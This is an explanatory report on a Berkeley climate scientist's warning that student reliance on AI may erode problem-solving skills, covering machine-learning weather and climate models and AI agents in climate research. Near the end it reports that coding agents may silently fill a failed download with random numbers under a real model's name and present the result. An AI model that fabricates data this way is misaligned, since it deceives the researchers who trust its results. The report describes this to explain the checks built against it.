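# William Boos's warning that AI could weaken students' problem-solving in climate science

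## What Boos said and the terms needed to follow it

In September 2026 William Boos, a climate scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Future of Climate conference that artificial intelligence (AI) is a "second revolution" in climate science. He also warned that students who rely on AI might lose important problem-solving skills.

The available record of the talk is brief, and only the phrase "second revolution" is in Boos's own words. His warning is paraphrased. It is not known who hosted the conference, where it took place, what reasons Boos gave or whether he proposed a remedy.

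Two researchers voiced similar concerns, though neither was explaining what Boos meant. On 1 October 2026, 上观新闻's *老师教不如AI教？* (2026), a Chinese news item whose title means roughly "Does AI teach better than teachers?", reported that Luo Jingjia, a professor of climate science at Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, was puzzled that students all use AI as a research tool and do not even need a teacher to show them how. In November, Wouter Mol's *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* (2026) listed "skill atrophy" second among six perceived threats to academic science, after the diverging aims of universities and AI companies.

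### Boos's research and teaching

Boos studies the large-scale physics of the atmosphere, especially in the tropics. He earned undergraduate degrees in physics and mathematics at the State University of New York at Binghamton and a doctorate in atmospheric science at MIT in 2008. According to Harvard University's *Bill Boos*, his thesis was on the abrupt start of monsoons, when the summer rains arrive and the prevailing winds reverse much faster than a linear account can explain. After two years as a fellow at Harvard, he worked at Yale from 2010 to 2017 and then moved to Berkeley, according to the dates in Academic Tree's *William R. Boos*.

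Monsoons are wind patterns that bring water to billions of people in Africa, Asia, Australia and the tropical Americas. Benefunder's profile of Boos in *Physics of Monsoons* gives the practical reason for studying them, which is that fairly small shifts in their position or strength can cause floods or famine. While at Yale, Boos also ran a public website on current monsoon conditions. Benefunder's *Using atmospheric fluid dynamics to understand monsoon changes* says that many people in monsoon regions lack well-funded weather agencies and may find even basic information useful.

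His best-known paper, written with Zhiming Kuang of Harvard, appeared in *Nature* in 2010. Exaly's *William Boos* (2024) lists 749 citations of it as of February 2024. Many scientists had thought that the Tibetan Plateau drives the South Asian monsoon by heating the air high above the ground. Boos and Kuang flattened the plateau in a computer model of the atmosphere but kept the narrow Himalayan range, and the large-scale monsoon hardly changed. They concluded that the mountains matter mainly as a barrier between the warm, moist air over India and the colder, drier air to the north.

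Boos still studies mountains. In March 2026 he gave a seminar at Florida State University on the water people get from high ground, which over half the world's population depends on. Wing (2026) announced the seminar in *TODAY 3 PM*, an email to colleagues there. Boos's abstract reported that rainfall over tropical mountains is extremely sensitive to the speed of the wind blowing across the slope. He has also worked with AI weather forecasts.

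According to the Salata Institute's *William Boos*, he teaches atmospheric dynamics, climate and extreme weather, advises students taking Berkeley's minor in climate science, and combines theory, analysis of observations and numerical modelling in his research. In September 2025 Boos (2025) mentioned on the social network Bluesky that he was leading a career-development course for 150 undergraduates. So he regularly works with the kind of students his warning concerns, although no record links the warning to a particular class or incident.

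### Weather, climate and the likely first revolution

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a given place and time. Climate is the statistics of weather over a long period, by convention about thirty years. These statistics include the averages, the usual range, and how often extremes occur. Bjorn Stevens, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, writes in an abstract in ADIA Lab's conference programme, *Agenda Day 1*, that climate emerges from the statistics of weather and changes because "the weather changes in response to external forcing". A forcing is an influence from outside the climate system, such as a rise in greenhouse gases.

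In April 2024 Boos announced one of his own results, a paper led by Yi Zhang that gave a 70% chance that the tropics would set a new record that year for wet-bulb temperature, a measure that combines heat and humidity. The reason was El Niño, a natural warm phase of the Pacific, on top of global warming. The paper gave odds for a whole region over a whole year, whereas no weather forecast could have predicted the day or the town so far ahead. Calculating those odds required working out which physical processes limit humid heat.

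To calculate weather or climate from physics, scientists use a numerical model, a computer program that solves physical equations on a grid. The program divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and moisture in each. The equations give the rate at which every quantity is changing, and the program moves the whole grid forward by a short step. In the simplest scheme,

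new value = old value + (rate of change × length of the time step)

and the program repeats this until it reaches the date its users want. A weather run starts from today's observations and covers days. A climate run covers decades or more, and its users care about the statistics of the simulated weather and not about the weather on any single simulated day. Clouds and other processes smaller than a box need approximate formulas, and scientists have to choose those formulas and their settings. Much of the judgement in climate modelling lies there, and in deciding whether an odd result reflects the real atmosphere or a flaw in the program.

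Numerical modelling is also the most likely candidate for the first of the two revolutions, though this is an interpretation because the record does not include Boos's own answer. Comparing AI to numerical modelling is familiar in the field. Notes on an interview with the climate modeller Andreas Prein, published in McCabe's *MODELING OUR CLIMATE FUTURE*, rank AI as the biggest revolution in weather forecasting since computer modelling arrived in the 1950s. Boos has also built much of his career on numerical models. Weather satellites, which gave scientists their first global view of the atmosphere, are another reasonable guess.

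### What "AI" covers

Machine learning is the part of AI in which a program finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, without a programmer writing out the rules. *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), a set of interviews with ten specialists for the climate publication Carbon Brief, shows that climate researchers use it for many tasks, from forecasting to analyzing satellite images. A learned forecast model, built with machine learning, predicts weather from patterns in past data, whereas a numerical model solves equations.

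Developers train language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on text. These models can answer questions and write prose or computer code. An AI agent is a language model that plans a task, runs code and other tools, and revises its work over many steps. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026), an account of a separate meeting in New York that same September, describes agents as working "with limited human oversight".

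The two halves of Boos's message may concern different kinds of AI. Learned forecast models have changed how meteorologists predict the weather, and they could easily be part of a "second revolution". His warning about students makes most sense as a warning about language models and agents, because a student can give them a problem set or ask them why a piece of code has crashed, which isn't possible with a learned forecast model. Mol, for one, uses "AI" in his essay to mean only agents built on language models.

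### Problem-solving skill, and two ways to end up without it

Problem-solving skill is the ability to frame an unfamiliar problem, choose a method, carry it out, and notice and fix errors. The 2010 monsoon paper required all of these. Boos and Kuang had to see that "mountains drive the monsoon" combined two ideas, heating and blocking, that could be tested separately. They then had to choose an experiment that would do so, get the altered model to run, and check that the result came from physics and not from a side effect of removing the plateau. A student project on, say, heatwaves in California is smaller but has the same parts: a vague question, a choice of data, some code, and a graph that looks wrong the first time.

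A student can turn in a good graph without having the skill to make one if an AI agent did the work. Unaided performance, meaning how well someone does a task without AI, is a better measure of skill.

"Lose" is an awkward verb for students because skill loss, strictly, is the decline of a skill that someone already had. A scientist who wrote her own analysis code for ten years, then let an agent write it for the next three, and now struggles without the agent has lost a skill. Mol's word "atrophy" fits her case. A first-year student who has never diagnosed a faulty simulation doesn't have that skill yet, and if an agent does all the diagnosing throughout his degree, he will never acquire it.

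The same student may lose one skill and never develop another. They may arrive at university competent at algebra, let it slide, and never learn to judge a model's output. The paraphrase of Boos's warning fits either reading, but the two require different evidence. A researcher can detect skill loss by testing the same people before and after a period of using AI. That comparison is little help for a skill that was absent at the start, where the researcher needs to compare the students' progress with that of similar students who practised without AI.

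Never acquiring a skill may also be harder to notice than losing one. The scientist in the example remembers what a correct analysis looked like and can tell that she has become slow. The student has no such memory, and his coursework may look excellent. A field can also lose a skill without any individual losing it, if experienced people retire and their successors never learned it.

### What must hold for the warning to be right

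The short record does not explain how relying on AI would lead students to lose problem-solving skills. One reconstruction, which Boos himself might have put differently, has four conditions: students hand over steps of the work to AI, doing those steps is how they develop the skill, nothing else replaces that practice, and climate science still needs the skill. The warning depends on all four, so a good argument against any one of them is enough to defeat it, at least for the skill and students in question. The conditions need not hold for every student, because Boos said this might happen to students who rely on AI, not that it will happen to everyone who uses it.

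Students can hand an agent most of the work that the definition of problem-solving skill covers, since it can plan an analysis, run the code and revise the result, including noticing and repairing some errors. Practising climate scientists already delegate some of this. The Star's *AI ‘scientists’ help human ones answer urgent climate questions* (2026) recounts how Zeke Hausfather of the research nonprofit Berkeley Earth used ChatGPT as a brainstorming and coding assistant to find new ways of charting record temperatures. But Hausfather already knew what a temperature record should look like. For students, Luo's remark is suggestive, but it is one professor's impression and doesn't measure which steps his students delegate. The steps matter because a student who asks an agent what to plot, and why, has handed over the framing of the problem, while one who only asks it to fix a plot's axis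 labels has handed over almost nothing of value.

Experiments give more direct evidence than classroom impressions about whether practicing those steps builds the skill. It plausibly does for debugging, where a student learns what the data are like by discovering what breaks. This is less obvious for chores such as converting file formats. Students also learn problem-solving from lectures, worked examples and watching an expert. If they learn mostly in those ways, handing the exercises to AI would weaken their skills less than Boos feared.

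Teachers have the most room to act in replacing the practice students lose when an agent writes their code. Students could still get practice in supervised exams, in fieldwork, or by checking the agent's output for mistakes. Luo does not want students to give up the tools. 上观新闻 quotes him as saying that the fundamental aim is for students to make better use of scientific tools to improve their own research ability. On that view, AI can be a source of practice, and the outcome depends on how a course uses it. But the replacement practice has to be part of students' timetables, and a course does not provide it simply by permitting AI.

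The last condition is the most open to dispute, and the answer keeps changing as AI improves. If agents come to frame, solve and check climate problems better than people do, a student who cannot do so unaided may have lost little of professional value. One reason to think the skill will stay useful is that someone has to catch mistakes, and Tandon lists overreliance on unverified results among the risks of AI in climate research. Verification is also unusually hard in this field. In the same set of interviews, Doug McNeall, who leads work on data-driven climate modelling at the UK Met Office, points out that climate projections concern conditions outside the observational record. Errors in a projection for 2080 may go unnoticed for decades, whereas a weather forecast can be checked within days.

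The phrase "second revolution" also suggests a reason to worry less, if numerical modelling was the first. Computers took over an enormous amount of arithmetic that forecasters would otherwise have done by hand. Few climate scientists would want it back, and working with the machines created new skills, including Boos's. The comparison is limited, though, because numerical models took over calculation and left people to decide what to calculate. When Boos and Kuang flattened Tibet, the computer calculated the winds, but the idea was theirs. An AI agent can propose the experiment as well. Giving a step to AI may also do damage even if people no longer need to do that step themselves. Graduates may not need to write plotting code from memory, but writing it may be how they learn to recognise a plot that is wrong.

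## How machine learning changed weather and climate prediction

Seven months before the conference, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that neural networks are driving "a second revolution in weather forecasting". They described the first as the development of numerical models. Boos was one of the paper's three corresponding authors, so he very probably had the same two revolutions in mind in September.

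Their case rests on access as well as accuracy. Numerical models need supercomputers, and poorer countries largely missed out on them. In some cases, one-day forecasts in low-income countries have been worse than seven-day forecasts in high-income ones. A weather office without a supercomputer can run and test a machine-learning forecast model for itself. But the paper is about weather, and Boos applied the phrase to climate science, where machine learning has a more mixed record.

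### Inside a numerical model

A numerical model needs starting values for every box in its grid. Stations, balloons and satellites leave many boxes without a direct measurement, so forecasters fill the gaps through data assimilation, adjusting a recent short forecast toward the new observations.

The rates of change come from conservation of mass and energy, a running account of water, and Newton's second law for the wind. For the eastward wind *u* in a parcel of moving air, Newton's law is roughly

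rate of change of *u* = −(1/ρ) × (∂p/∂x) + *f* × *v* + *F*

where ρ is the density of the air, ∂p/∂x is how steeply pressure rises toward the east, *v* is the northward wind, *f* depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation, and *F* is friction. Air accelerates from high pressure toward low, and the Earth's rotation turns it to the right in the northern hemisphere.

The size of the boxes limits the length of the time step. In simple schemes, nothing may travel much more than one box per step, or the computed values grow without limit. With boxes 10 km wide and waves moving at 300 metres a second, that limits a step to about 33 seconds. Modern programs use mathematical techniques to stretch this to several minutes. Even so, halving the width of the boxes gives four times as many boxes and requires about twice as many steps, so the program must do about eight times as much arithmetic.

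Some processes are too small for the grid to represent directly. The rising core of a thunderstorm may be only a kilometre or two across, much smaller than a 10 km box, so the program estimates the storm's effect from the averages for the box, a method called parameterization. If the air near the ground is warm and moist enough to rise, a formula turns some of its vapour into rain and moves the released heat upward. The formulas contain adjustable numbers, such as how quickly a rising cloud mixes with the drier air around it, and two competent groups may set them differently. Thompson (2026) explains in *Dmitrii Kochkov*, a *Scientific American* profile of a Google researcher, that these approximations can introduce errors and biases.

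Even a perfect program's forecasts would eventually go wrong because the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny error at the start grows into a different forecast. Weather centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and use the spread to estimate probabilities. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 forecasts in its ensemble. The method has worked very well. Marcou (2026) writes in *The rains are coming*, an article in a Berkeley magazine, that a seven-day forecast today is as good as a three-day forecast was in the 1980s. But only the richest countries can afford to run large ensembles.

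### Inside a learned forecast model

A learned forecast model replaces the equations with a function fitted to the past. Developers usually start from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, and cut it into pairs of a state of the atmosphere and the state one step later, typically six hours. They look for a function *f* such that

x(t+1) = f(x(t))

Here x(t) is the entire state at time t, with every variable at every grid point. The function *f*, which is unrelated to the *f* in the wind equation, is a neural network, a long chain of simple operations with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds in a past state, compares the output with what the atmosphere actually did, and averages the squared errors over the grid. It then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that average, and repeats this across decades of weather.

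To forecast further ahead, the program uses its output as the next input. Two steps give x(t+2) = f(f(x(t))), and a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. Errors also carry over into the next step, so developers often train a model on several steps in a row. Google trained GraphCast on forecasts of up to three days.

Training these models takes far more computing power than running them. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that a new forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor, and Marcou writes that most of these models can run on a laptop. A student can now produce a global forecast without having seen the wind equation above.

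The learned models still depend on numerical ones, however. ERA5 itself combines observations with a numerical model, and most learned models still take their starting conditions from data assimilation. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that if numerical modelling deteriorates, so will the data, starting conditions and benchmarks on which the AI models depend. Expertise in numerical modelling is therefore still needed, even if AI models make the daily forecasts.

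### Why minimising average error smooths out extremes

Suppose a storm will drop 100 mm of rain on one of two equally likely towns and none on the other. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time and off by 100 mm in both towns the other half, so the squared error averages 5,000 per town. Forecasting 50 mm for both towns gives a lower squared error, 2,500 per town every time, even though it can't rain 50 mm in both.

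This holds in general. If X is the uncertain outcome and c is the forecast, then

expected squared error = variance of X + (mean of X − c)²

A forecaster can't change the variance of the possible outcomes, so the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is always their mean. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict this mean, and averaging flattens peaks. The effect grows with lead time because the possible outcomes spread apart. Barnes (2026), in *Climate Information in the AI Era*, a seminar for the electricity industry, described such models as learning to "hedge toward the middle", which is often fine for daily forecasts but a serious limitation for anyone planning around extremes.

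An early global test seemed to confirm the worry. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, compared with ECMWF's high-resolution numerical forecast. Wessel and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because a numerical run simulates one possible future, including its peaks, whereas these AI models predicted the average of many. The muted extremes result from what developers trained the models to predict, so this test doesn't show that the models lack the information.

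Newer learned models produce ensembles, and some developers train them with a different score:

score = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between members

Lower scores are better. In the storm example, an ensemble whose members all predict 50 mm scores 50 for each town. If half the members predict 100 mm and half predict zero, the score is 50 − 25 = 25, so the model now does better by predicting both possible outcomes.

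Wessel and colleagues tested how well two machine-learning ensembles forecast heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, the learned models' scores were 24% and 21% better than those of ECMWF's numerical ensemble. The records were for a particular place, month and hour, so an unusually mild January night could count. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the numerical ensemble had forecast, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, the better of the learned models. A standard statistical correction reduced the numerical ensemble's misses to about the same level, but the corrected forecasts predicted too many records.

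In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) raised the thresholds past the old records, again for 2022. As the thresholds became more extreme, the lead of the four learned ensembles they tested grew for heat but shrank for wind. With older single-forecast models, they also found that changing the dataset used as the truth could reverse the rankings. The smoothing problem therefore looks largely solved for heat a few days ahead, though both tests covered only 2022.

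### Daily forecasts and hurricanes

ECMWF launched its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) as an operational service in early 2025. The climate scientist William Collins told Tandon that the centre now uses it alongside the traditional system in its official forecasts. On many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, AIFS beats leading numerical models by up to 20% and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast, according to *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, a press statement from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. That description seems to be ECMWF's own.

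Hurricanes are a harder test because models have few examples of the strongest storms to learn from. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles, including Google DeepMind's GenCast and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2), on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational AI models had a larger advantage over ECMWF's numerical ensemble near the cyclones than across the whole globe.

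Machine learning models have predicted a storm's track better than its strength, and earlier models tended to underpredict the most intense storms. The study described in Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* found that leading AI systems predict tracks well but have physical limitations in how they simulate the storms.

### Hybrids and emulators

NeuralGCM, a hybrid model built by Dmitrii Kochkov and his colleagues at Google, solves the physical equations for large-scale atmospheric flow but replaces the approximations for clouds and other small processes with a neural network trained on past weather. Thompson reports that it forecasts weather up to 15 days ahead as well as the best models and reproduces past temperature patterns at least as accurately as the leading conventional models.

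Other researchers combine separate models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a team studying the North China floods of July 2023 that ran a regional numerical model, using Pangu-Weather instead of a conventional global forecast for the conditions at its edges. This extended useful forecasts of the heaviest rain, 400 mm or more, from three days ahead to 8.5.

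Putting learned parts into established climate models has gone less well. In his review *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) describes such hybrids as mostly experimental and slower to arrive than he had expected. The old models are in Fortran and the learned components are usually in Python, and joining the two is harder than it sounds. The learned components also become unstable or produce nonsensical results more often than the formulas they replace.

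The clearest success Schmidt describes is emulation. An emulator is a fast model trained to reproduce the output of a slower numerical model. Climate scientists use emulators to tune models, estimate results for scenarios they had no time to run, and enlarge ensembles. Schmidt uses the word more broadly, to include weather models such as AIFS. A scientist who doubts an emulator's output can check it by running the original model, which is a good reason to trust emulators more than learned models that can't be checked this way.

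Barnes described how her group and its partners use this speed to give power companies 100 versions of the weather from 2025 to 2045. They take ten plausible paths for ocean temperatures over that period and run an emulator called ACE2 ten times on each. She also showed work in which AI generated 1,000 versions of each tropical cyclone season. These simulations indicated that the very active 2020 season was a one-in-200 event, a figure that no one could work out from the observed season alone.

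### The monsoon forecasts of 2025

Boos took part in one of the largest practical uses of these models. In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent forecasts of the start of the monsoon rains to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The Chicago statement quotes Boos as a contributor, and he and Tyler Yang of his Berkeley department are co-authors of both main scientific papers.

The date of monsoon onset matters because seeds planted after a false start can die in the dry spell that follows. According to Marcou, Boos was interested because no one had shown whether AI forecasts could help with a "locally specific, societally consequential problem". Developers had trained the models to do well on average over the whole planet, not to predict local monsoon onset.

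The team first had to decide what monsoon "onset" means, since no learned model could have supplied the definition. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the first wet day of a five-day spell with at least the usual rainfall for such a spell in that place, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. The team also ruled out any date before the monsoon's official arrival in Kerala, in the far south, because farmers in focus groups generally did not regard rain in April or May as the monsoon.

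Masiwal and colleagues then tested six AI models and ECMWF's numerical model on past seasons. Up to 15 days ahead, most of the models predicted the onset date about two days more accurately than the historical average did. According to the press statement, NeuralGCM and AIFS "consistently outperformed" the other models, but Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was best on every measure and in every region, and that the sample was too small for a definitive ranking. ECMWF's numerical model was one of the few that stayed useful for about three weeks. The choice of models depended on cost and convenience as well as accuracy. The AI models were also easy to run on old seasons, some as far back as 1965, in the same version that would make the real forecasts.

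The third ingredient was a statistical model of what a farmer already knows. A farmer who has seen no steady rain by late June knows that it must still be coming, and the model captures this with a simple rule:

chance of onset next week, given none so far = chance of onset in that week ÷ chance of onset after today

For one region at about 18°N, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. The chance rises to 42% if they have not started by then. Aitken and colleagues required any forecast they sent out to beat this updated estimate, and neither AI model could do so alone beyond one week.

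They therefore blended all three. For each two-degree grid square, the blend combines the rule's probabilities with the wettest five days and the driest ten days that each AI model predicts for the coming weeks. A regression, fitted to the seasons from 2000 to 2024, weights these inputs and gives the probability that onset will come in the first, second, third or fourth week, or later. A wet spell in an AI forecast counts for more when wet spells usually last at that time of year. At one week, the blend's Brier score was about 15% better than that of the farmer's rule and 25% better than that of the historical average. The advantage shrank in later weeks but lasted the full four.

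The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled on 29 May for more than two weeks. On 20 May, NeuralGCM and AIFS had already forecast the early rain in the south and then a dry period of almost three weeks across much of central India. Over the season, the blend scored about 20% better than the historical average. This is impressive, but it is only one season. In seven of the 28 grid squares that received forecasts, the first message went out after the rains had begun, by the team's definition.

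### Weather that a model has never seen

The stall was unusual for India. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) considers two ways a learned model might predict weather beyond anything in its training data for a place. The model might extrapolate from weaker events in the same place, or it might "translocate", using equally strong events from elsewhere in its training data.

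In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, members of the same University of Chicago group had already tried this with cyclones. When they removed all storms of Category 3 and above from the training data, the model could not forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed these storms from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast Category 5 storms there, using what it had learned from the other basins.

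The idea for the cyclone experiments had come from the group's analysis of the Dubai flood of April 2024. In the ERA5 data, rainfall around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the previous maximum in the training period was 33 mm. GraphCast predicted 55 mm five days ahead, and ECMWF's numerical model also forecast the storm fairly well. To find out how GraphCast had done it, Sun and colleagues retrained it briefly on data in which they capped rainfall at 30 mm in similar storms outside the Dubai area. If GraphCast had been extrapolating from local storms, the change should have made no difference. Instead, its forecast fell to just over 30 mm, although it still got the winds and pressure right.

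Hassanzadeh called the discovery that the models learn from other regions "an encouraging finding that was not expected", according to Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI accurately predict weather?* (2026). But in the same work, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm of rain for five of the strongest recent storms of this type in the northern hemisphere, which brought about 90 to 100 mm. Its training data contained a storm of 126 mm. Some of the shortfall comes from the smoothing described earlier, but Sun and colleagues found no sign of extrapolation.

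*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (October 2026) describes a rainfall model called StormGen that was trained without the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. The model still generated storms beyond the limit of its training data, but the researchers helped it by supplying each storm's initial rainfall and setting it to produce extreme storms. Generating a plausible storm is also easier than predicting when and where a real one will strike.

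### Climates outside the training data

Data from other regions could help machine-learning models predict some effects of climate change, for example when a place's future storms resemble those another place has now. But the hottest and most humid places on Earth may face conditions that no region has today, which would leave the models without comparable data. That gap matters for problems such as humid heat in the tropics, which Boos studies.

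A weather forecaster wants to know what follows from today's conditions, whereas a climate scientist may want to know what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled. If carbon dioxide is not an input to *f*, doubling it does not change the prediction. If it is, the model has to learn its effect from training data that cover only a few decades of slow increase, during which much else changed too. "So, where does the data come from to inform the models?" Collins asked in his interview with Tandon, and he called this the central challenge for the field.

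Early tests went badly. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) simulated the storm behind the 2017 emergency at California's Oroville Dam in a warmer climate, using a numerical model as the reference. Two of the AI models lost almost all of the effect of the warming within 24 hours of simulated time. Models have improved greatly since then, but in May 2026 Barnes reported a related fault, showing that AI weather models drift toward the climate of an earlier period when run forward for nine days.

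Schmidt describes a similar result from AIMIP, a project that compares learned models of the atmosphere. The models work well on the short forecasts their developers designed them for, but when the project's scientists raise ocean temperatures uniformly, the models' responses differ widely and are mostly unreliable. Schmidt explains that the models learn correlations and make predictions as if these will persist. In ERA5, each day is usually much like the one before, so a learned model tends to stay near its current state after the sea suddenly warms, whereas a numerical model would warm up.

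Numerical models also have trouble predicting a warmer climate, because modellers adjust the cloud formulas to match the present one. But the equations for air and heat still hold in a warmer world, which gives scientists some reason to trust the models' predictions before there are data to check them. Researchers at Schmidt's workshop discussed running numerical models with abrupt, almost random changes in ocean temperature and training emulators on the results, to give the emulators a better chance of separating causes from coincidences. This would still require people who know how to set up a numerical model and what to test with it.

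Schmidt thinks none of the emulators is a real climate model yet. They don't respond to carbon dioxide, nobody can test them on the last ice age, and they don't explain why anything changes. If the second revolution in climate science is under way, the most surprising part for him was that AI agents can rewrite a full ocean model's code.

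## What AI agents do in climate research and student projects

A learned forecast model replaces a calculation, but the student who runs it still has to decide what to forecast and whether to believe the result. An AI agent can make those decisions too, which is why the warning mainly concerns agents. At the Columbia meeting on agents in late September 2026, Ignacio Lopez Gomez of Google Research compared forecasting models, numerical or learned, to a very good hammer. He said an agent is more like "a blacksmith that you can hire", according to Columbia Climate School.

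### Rewriting and extending climate models

Most climate models are written in Fortran and run on conventional processors. According to Schmidt, the kind of code rewriting that surprised him used to take years and cost millions of dollars, and only a few groups tried it. In *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate a full ocean and sea-ice model into JAX, a Python framework that runs on graphics processors, and checked the new code piece by piece against the original. Unlike the Fortran version, the new code can calculate in a single backward pass how much a result depends on a setting at every point of the ocean grid.

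Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026) did similar work on a land surface model in *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*. Their program first maps the dependencies between modules to decide the order of translation. Agents then translate each module and fix it until it compiles. The new code must also match numbers produced by the original Fortran.

Agents are well suited to translating programs because the old program provides an exact answer to check the new one against. Stephan Hoyer, a computational scientist at Periodic Labs, told the Columbia meeting that developers get their most valuable training data from tasks with answers a computer can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. He said agents are much weaker when the measure of success is fuzzy, and he doubted that anyone could easily train them to run a research agenda over several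 years.

Hoyer's most relevant example for students was a job he could have given to one. His team had written the part of an atmospheric model that solves the equations of motion, and he wanted to add a different method for computing how the wind carries things along. He estimated that a PhD intern might have done it in three months, with some risk of failure. He gave it to Claude one Sunday afternoon, and Claude basically finished it in a couple of hours with very little supervision. This is one anecdote, from an expert who knew what to ask for.

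Lopez Gomez described a forecasting system for California that his group built with agents in one to two months and that outperforms the state's current operational forecasts. Sarika de Bruyn of LEAP, the research centre that hosted the meeting, said a member of the public had used the centre's agent to show that a neighbourhood was at risk from heat waves, and had successfully argued for sprinkler caps on the local hydrants.

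### Framing the question and choosing the data

*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest documented case to an AI agent answering a student's research question, such as whether heavy monsoon rain has increased in a region. The system works with the archive of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), for which more than 30 modelling groups have run the same experiments. In seven demonstrations, the agent started from a plain-English prompt, searched a library of 6,581 papers, found and downloaded model output, ran an analysis, drew figures and wrote up the results. One demonstration included rainfall in the South Asian monsoon.

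The student's question is too vague to compute because "heavy" could mean days with at least 100 mm, the wettest 5% of days, or the wettest day of each year, and these can have different trends. An agent turns the question into a plan. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) built an agent, described in *ClimAgent*, that first identifies the assumptions and aims of a problem and then divides it into parts. For questions about air pollution, the parts are collecting data, modelling the wind, running a simulation and calculating the result. Wang and colleagues report that the agent's solutions scored 40% higher for rigour and practicality than those of a language model alone. But a sensible plan can still use the wrong definition. CMIP-Forge defined the monsoon region as 5° to 30°N and 60° to 100°E, which includes much of the Arabian Sea and the Bay of Bengal, so a student interested in floods would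 have to exclude the sea.

Sameer Mohammed of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said at the Columbia meeting that the hard part is now defining what the code should do, rather than writing it.

Next the student needs data. The CMIP archive uses exact codes for 1,313 variables, 323 experiments and 132 models, so part of an agent's job is to translate the student's request into those codes. CMIP-Forge does this for phrases such as "sea surface temperature from MPI", which could save a beginner hours of frustration.

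Deciding which data can answer the question is harder. CMIP-Forge's tool for fetching ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, downloads monthly averages. A month with 300 mm of rain may have had 10 mm every day or 100 mm on each of three days, and only the second pattern includes heavy rain by the 100 mm definition. An agent limited to this tool could correctly calculate the trend in monthly rainfall without answering the student's question.

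*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice on a large scale, with 405 tasks about 199 real disasters and extreme events. The agent received a folder of files for each event, typically about 34, and had to work out which ones it needed. Each task required seven sources on average. In a task on the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, for example, the arithmetic was easy, but the agent had to tell an hourly temperature record from a coarser summary and use the same hours for heat and humidity.

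Cui and colleagues then removed one obstacle at a time on a smaller set of tasks. Telling the agent which files were relevant raised its score from 66 to 81 out of 100, while giving it a high-level plan made no clear difference. So once someone has defined the question well, the agent's main weakness seems to be finding the right evidence, and a student who leaves that step to an agent is relying on it for the part it seems to do worst.

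### Writing and running the code

The agent now takes the plan and the files and returns a working script, usually much faster than a student could. Error messages are seldom a problem because the agent can read them and try again. Mistakes are dangerous when they produce a wrong but believable number.

Units are a common source of errors. CMIP models give rainfall in kilograms per square metre per second, which a script has to multiply by 86,400 to get millimetres per day. ERA5 gives accumulated depths in metres. Calendars also cause errors, since some climate models have no leap years and others give every month 30 days. Pantiukhin and colleagues list mishandled calendars and confusion between accumulated amounts and rates among the errors that can silently corrupt an agent's results.

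Averages over a region can also go wrong. On an ordinary latitude–longitude grid, boxes shrink toward the poles, so the correct average is

regional mean = sum of (cos φ × rainfall) ÷ sum of cos φ

where φ is the latitude of each box. A box at 30°N covers about 13% less ground than one at 5°N, so leaving out the cosine would probably do little harm in the monsoon project. In a global average it matters much more, because a box at 60° has half the area of one at the equator. Pantiukhin and colleagues found that written instructions did not reliably prevent such mistakes. They added a program that inspects the agent's code before it runs and warns about unweighted averages, and they supplied tested functions for the agent to use instead of writing its own.

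The same program checks for invented data. If a download fails, an agent may fill a variable named after a real climate model with random numbers and carry on. The resulting graph could look plausible. A student who had downloaded the files by hand would know that a file was missing.

### Finding the faults

CMIP-Forge sends finished analyses to two language models from different companies for review. Each receives the code, the figures and basic statistics from the run, and recommends that the agent accept, revise or reject the analysis.

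The review caught a serious error in a project on El Niño. The agent had ranked climate models by how closely the timing of their El Niño variability matched the historical record. But a climate model that runs freely from the nineteenth century isn't expected to produce El Niños in the same years as the real Pacific, so the ranking penalised models for chance differences in timing. After the review, the agent compared the overall distribution of the variability instead. Many students would have missed the error, and some supervisors might have too.

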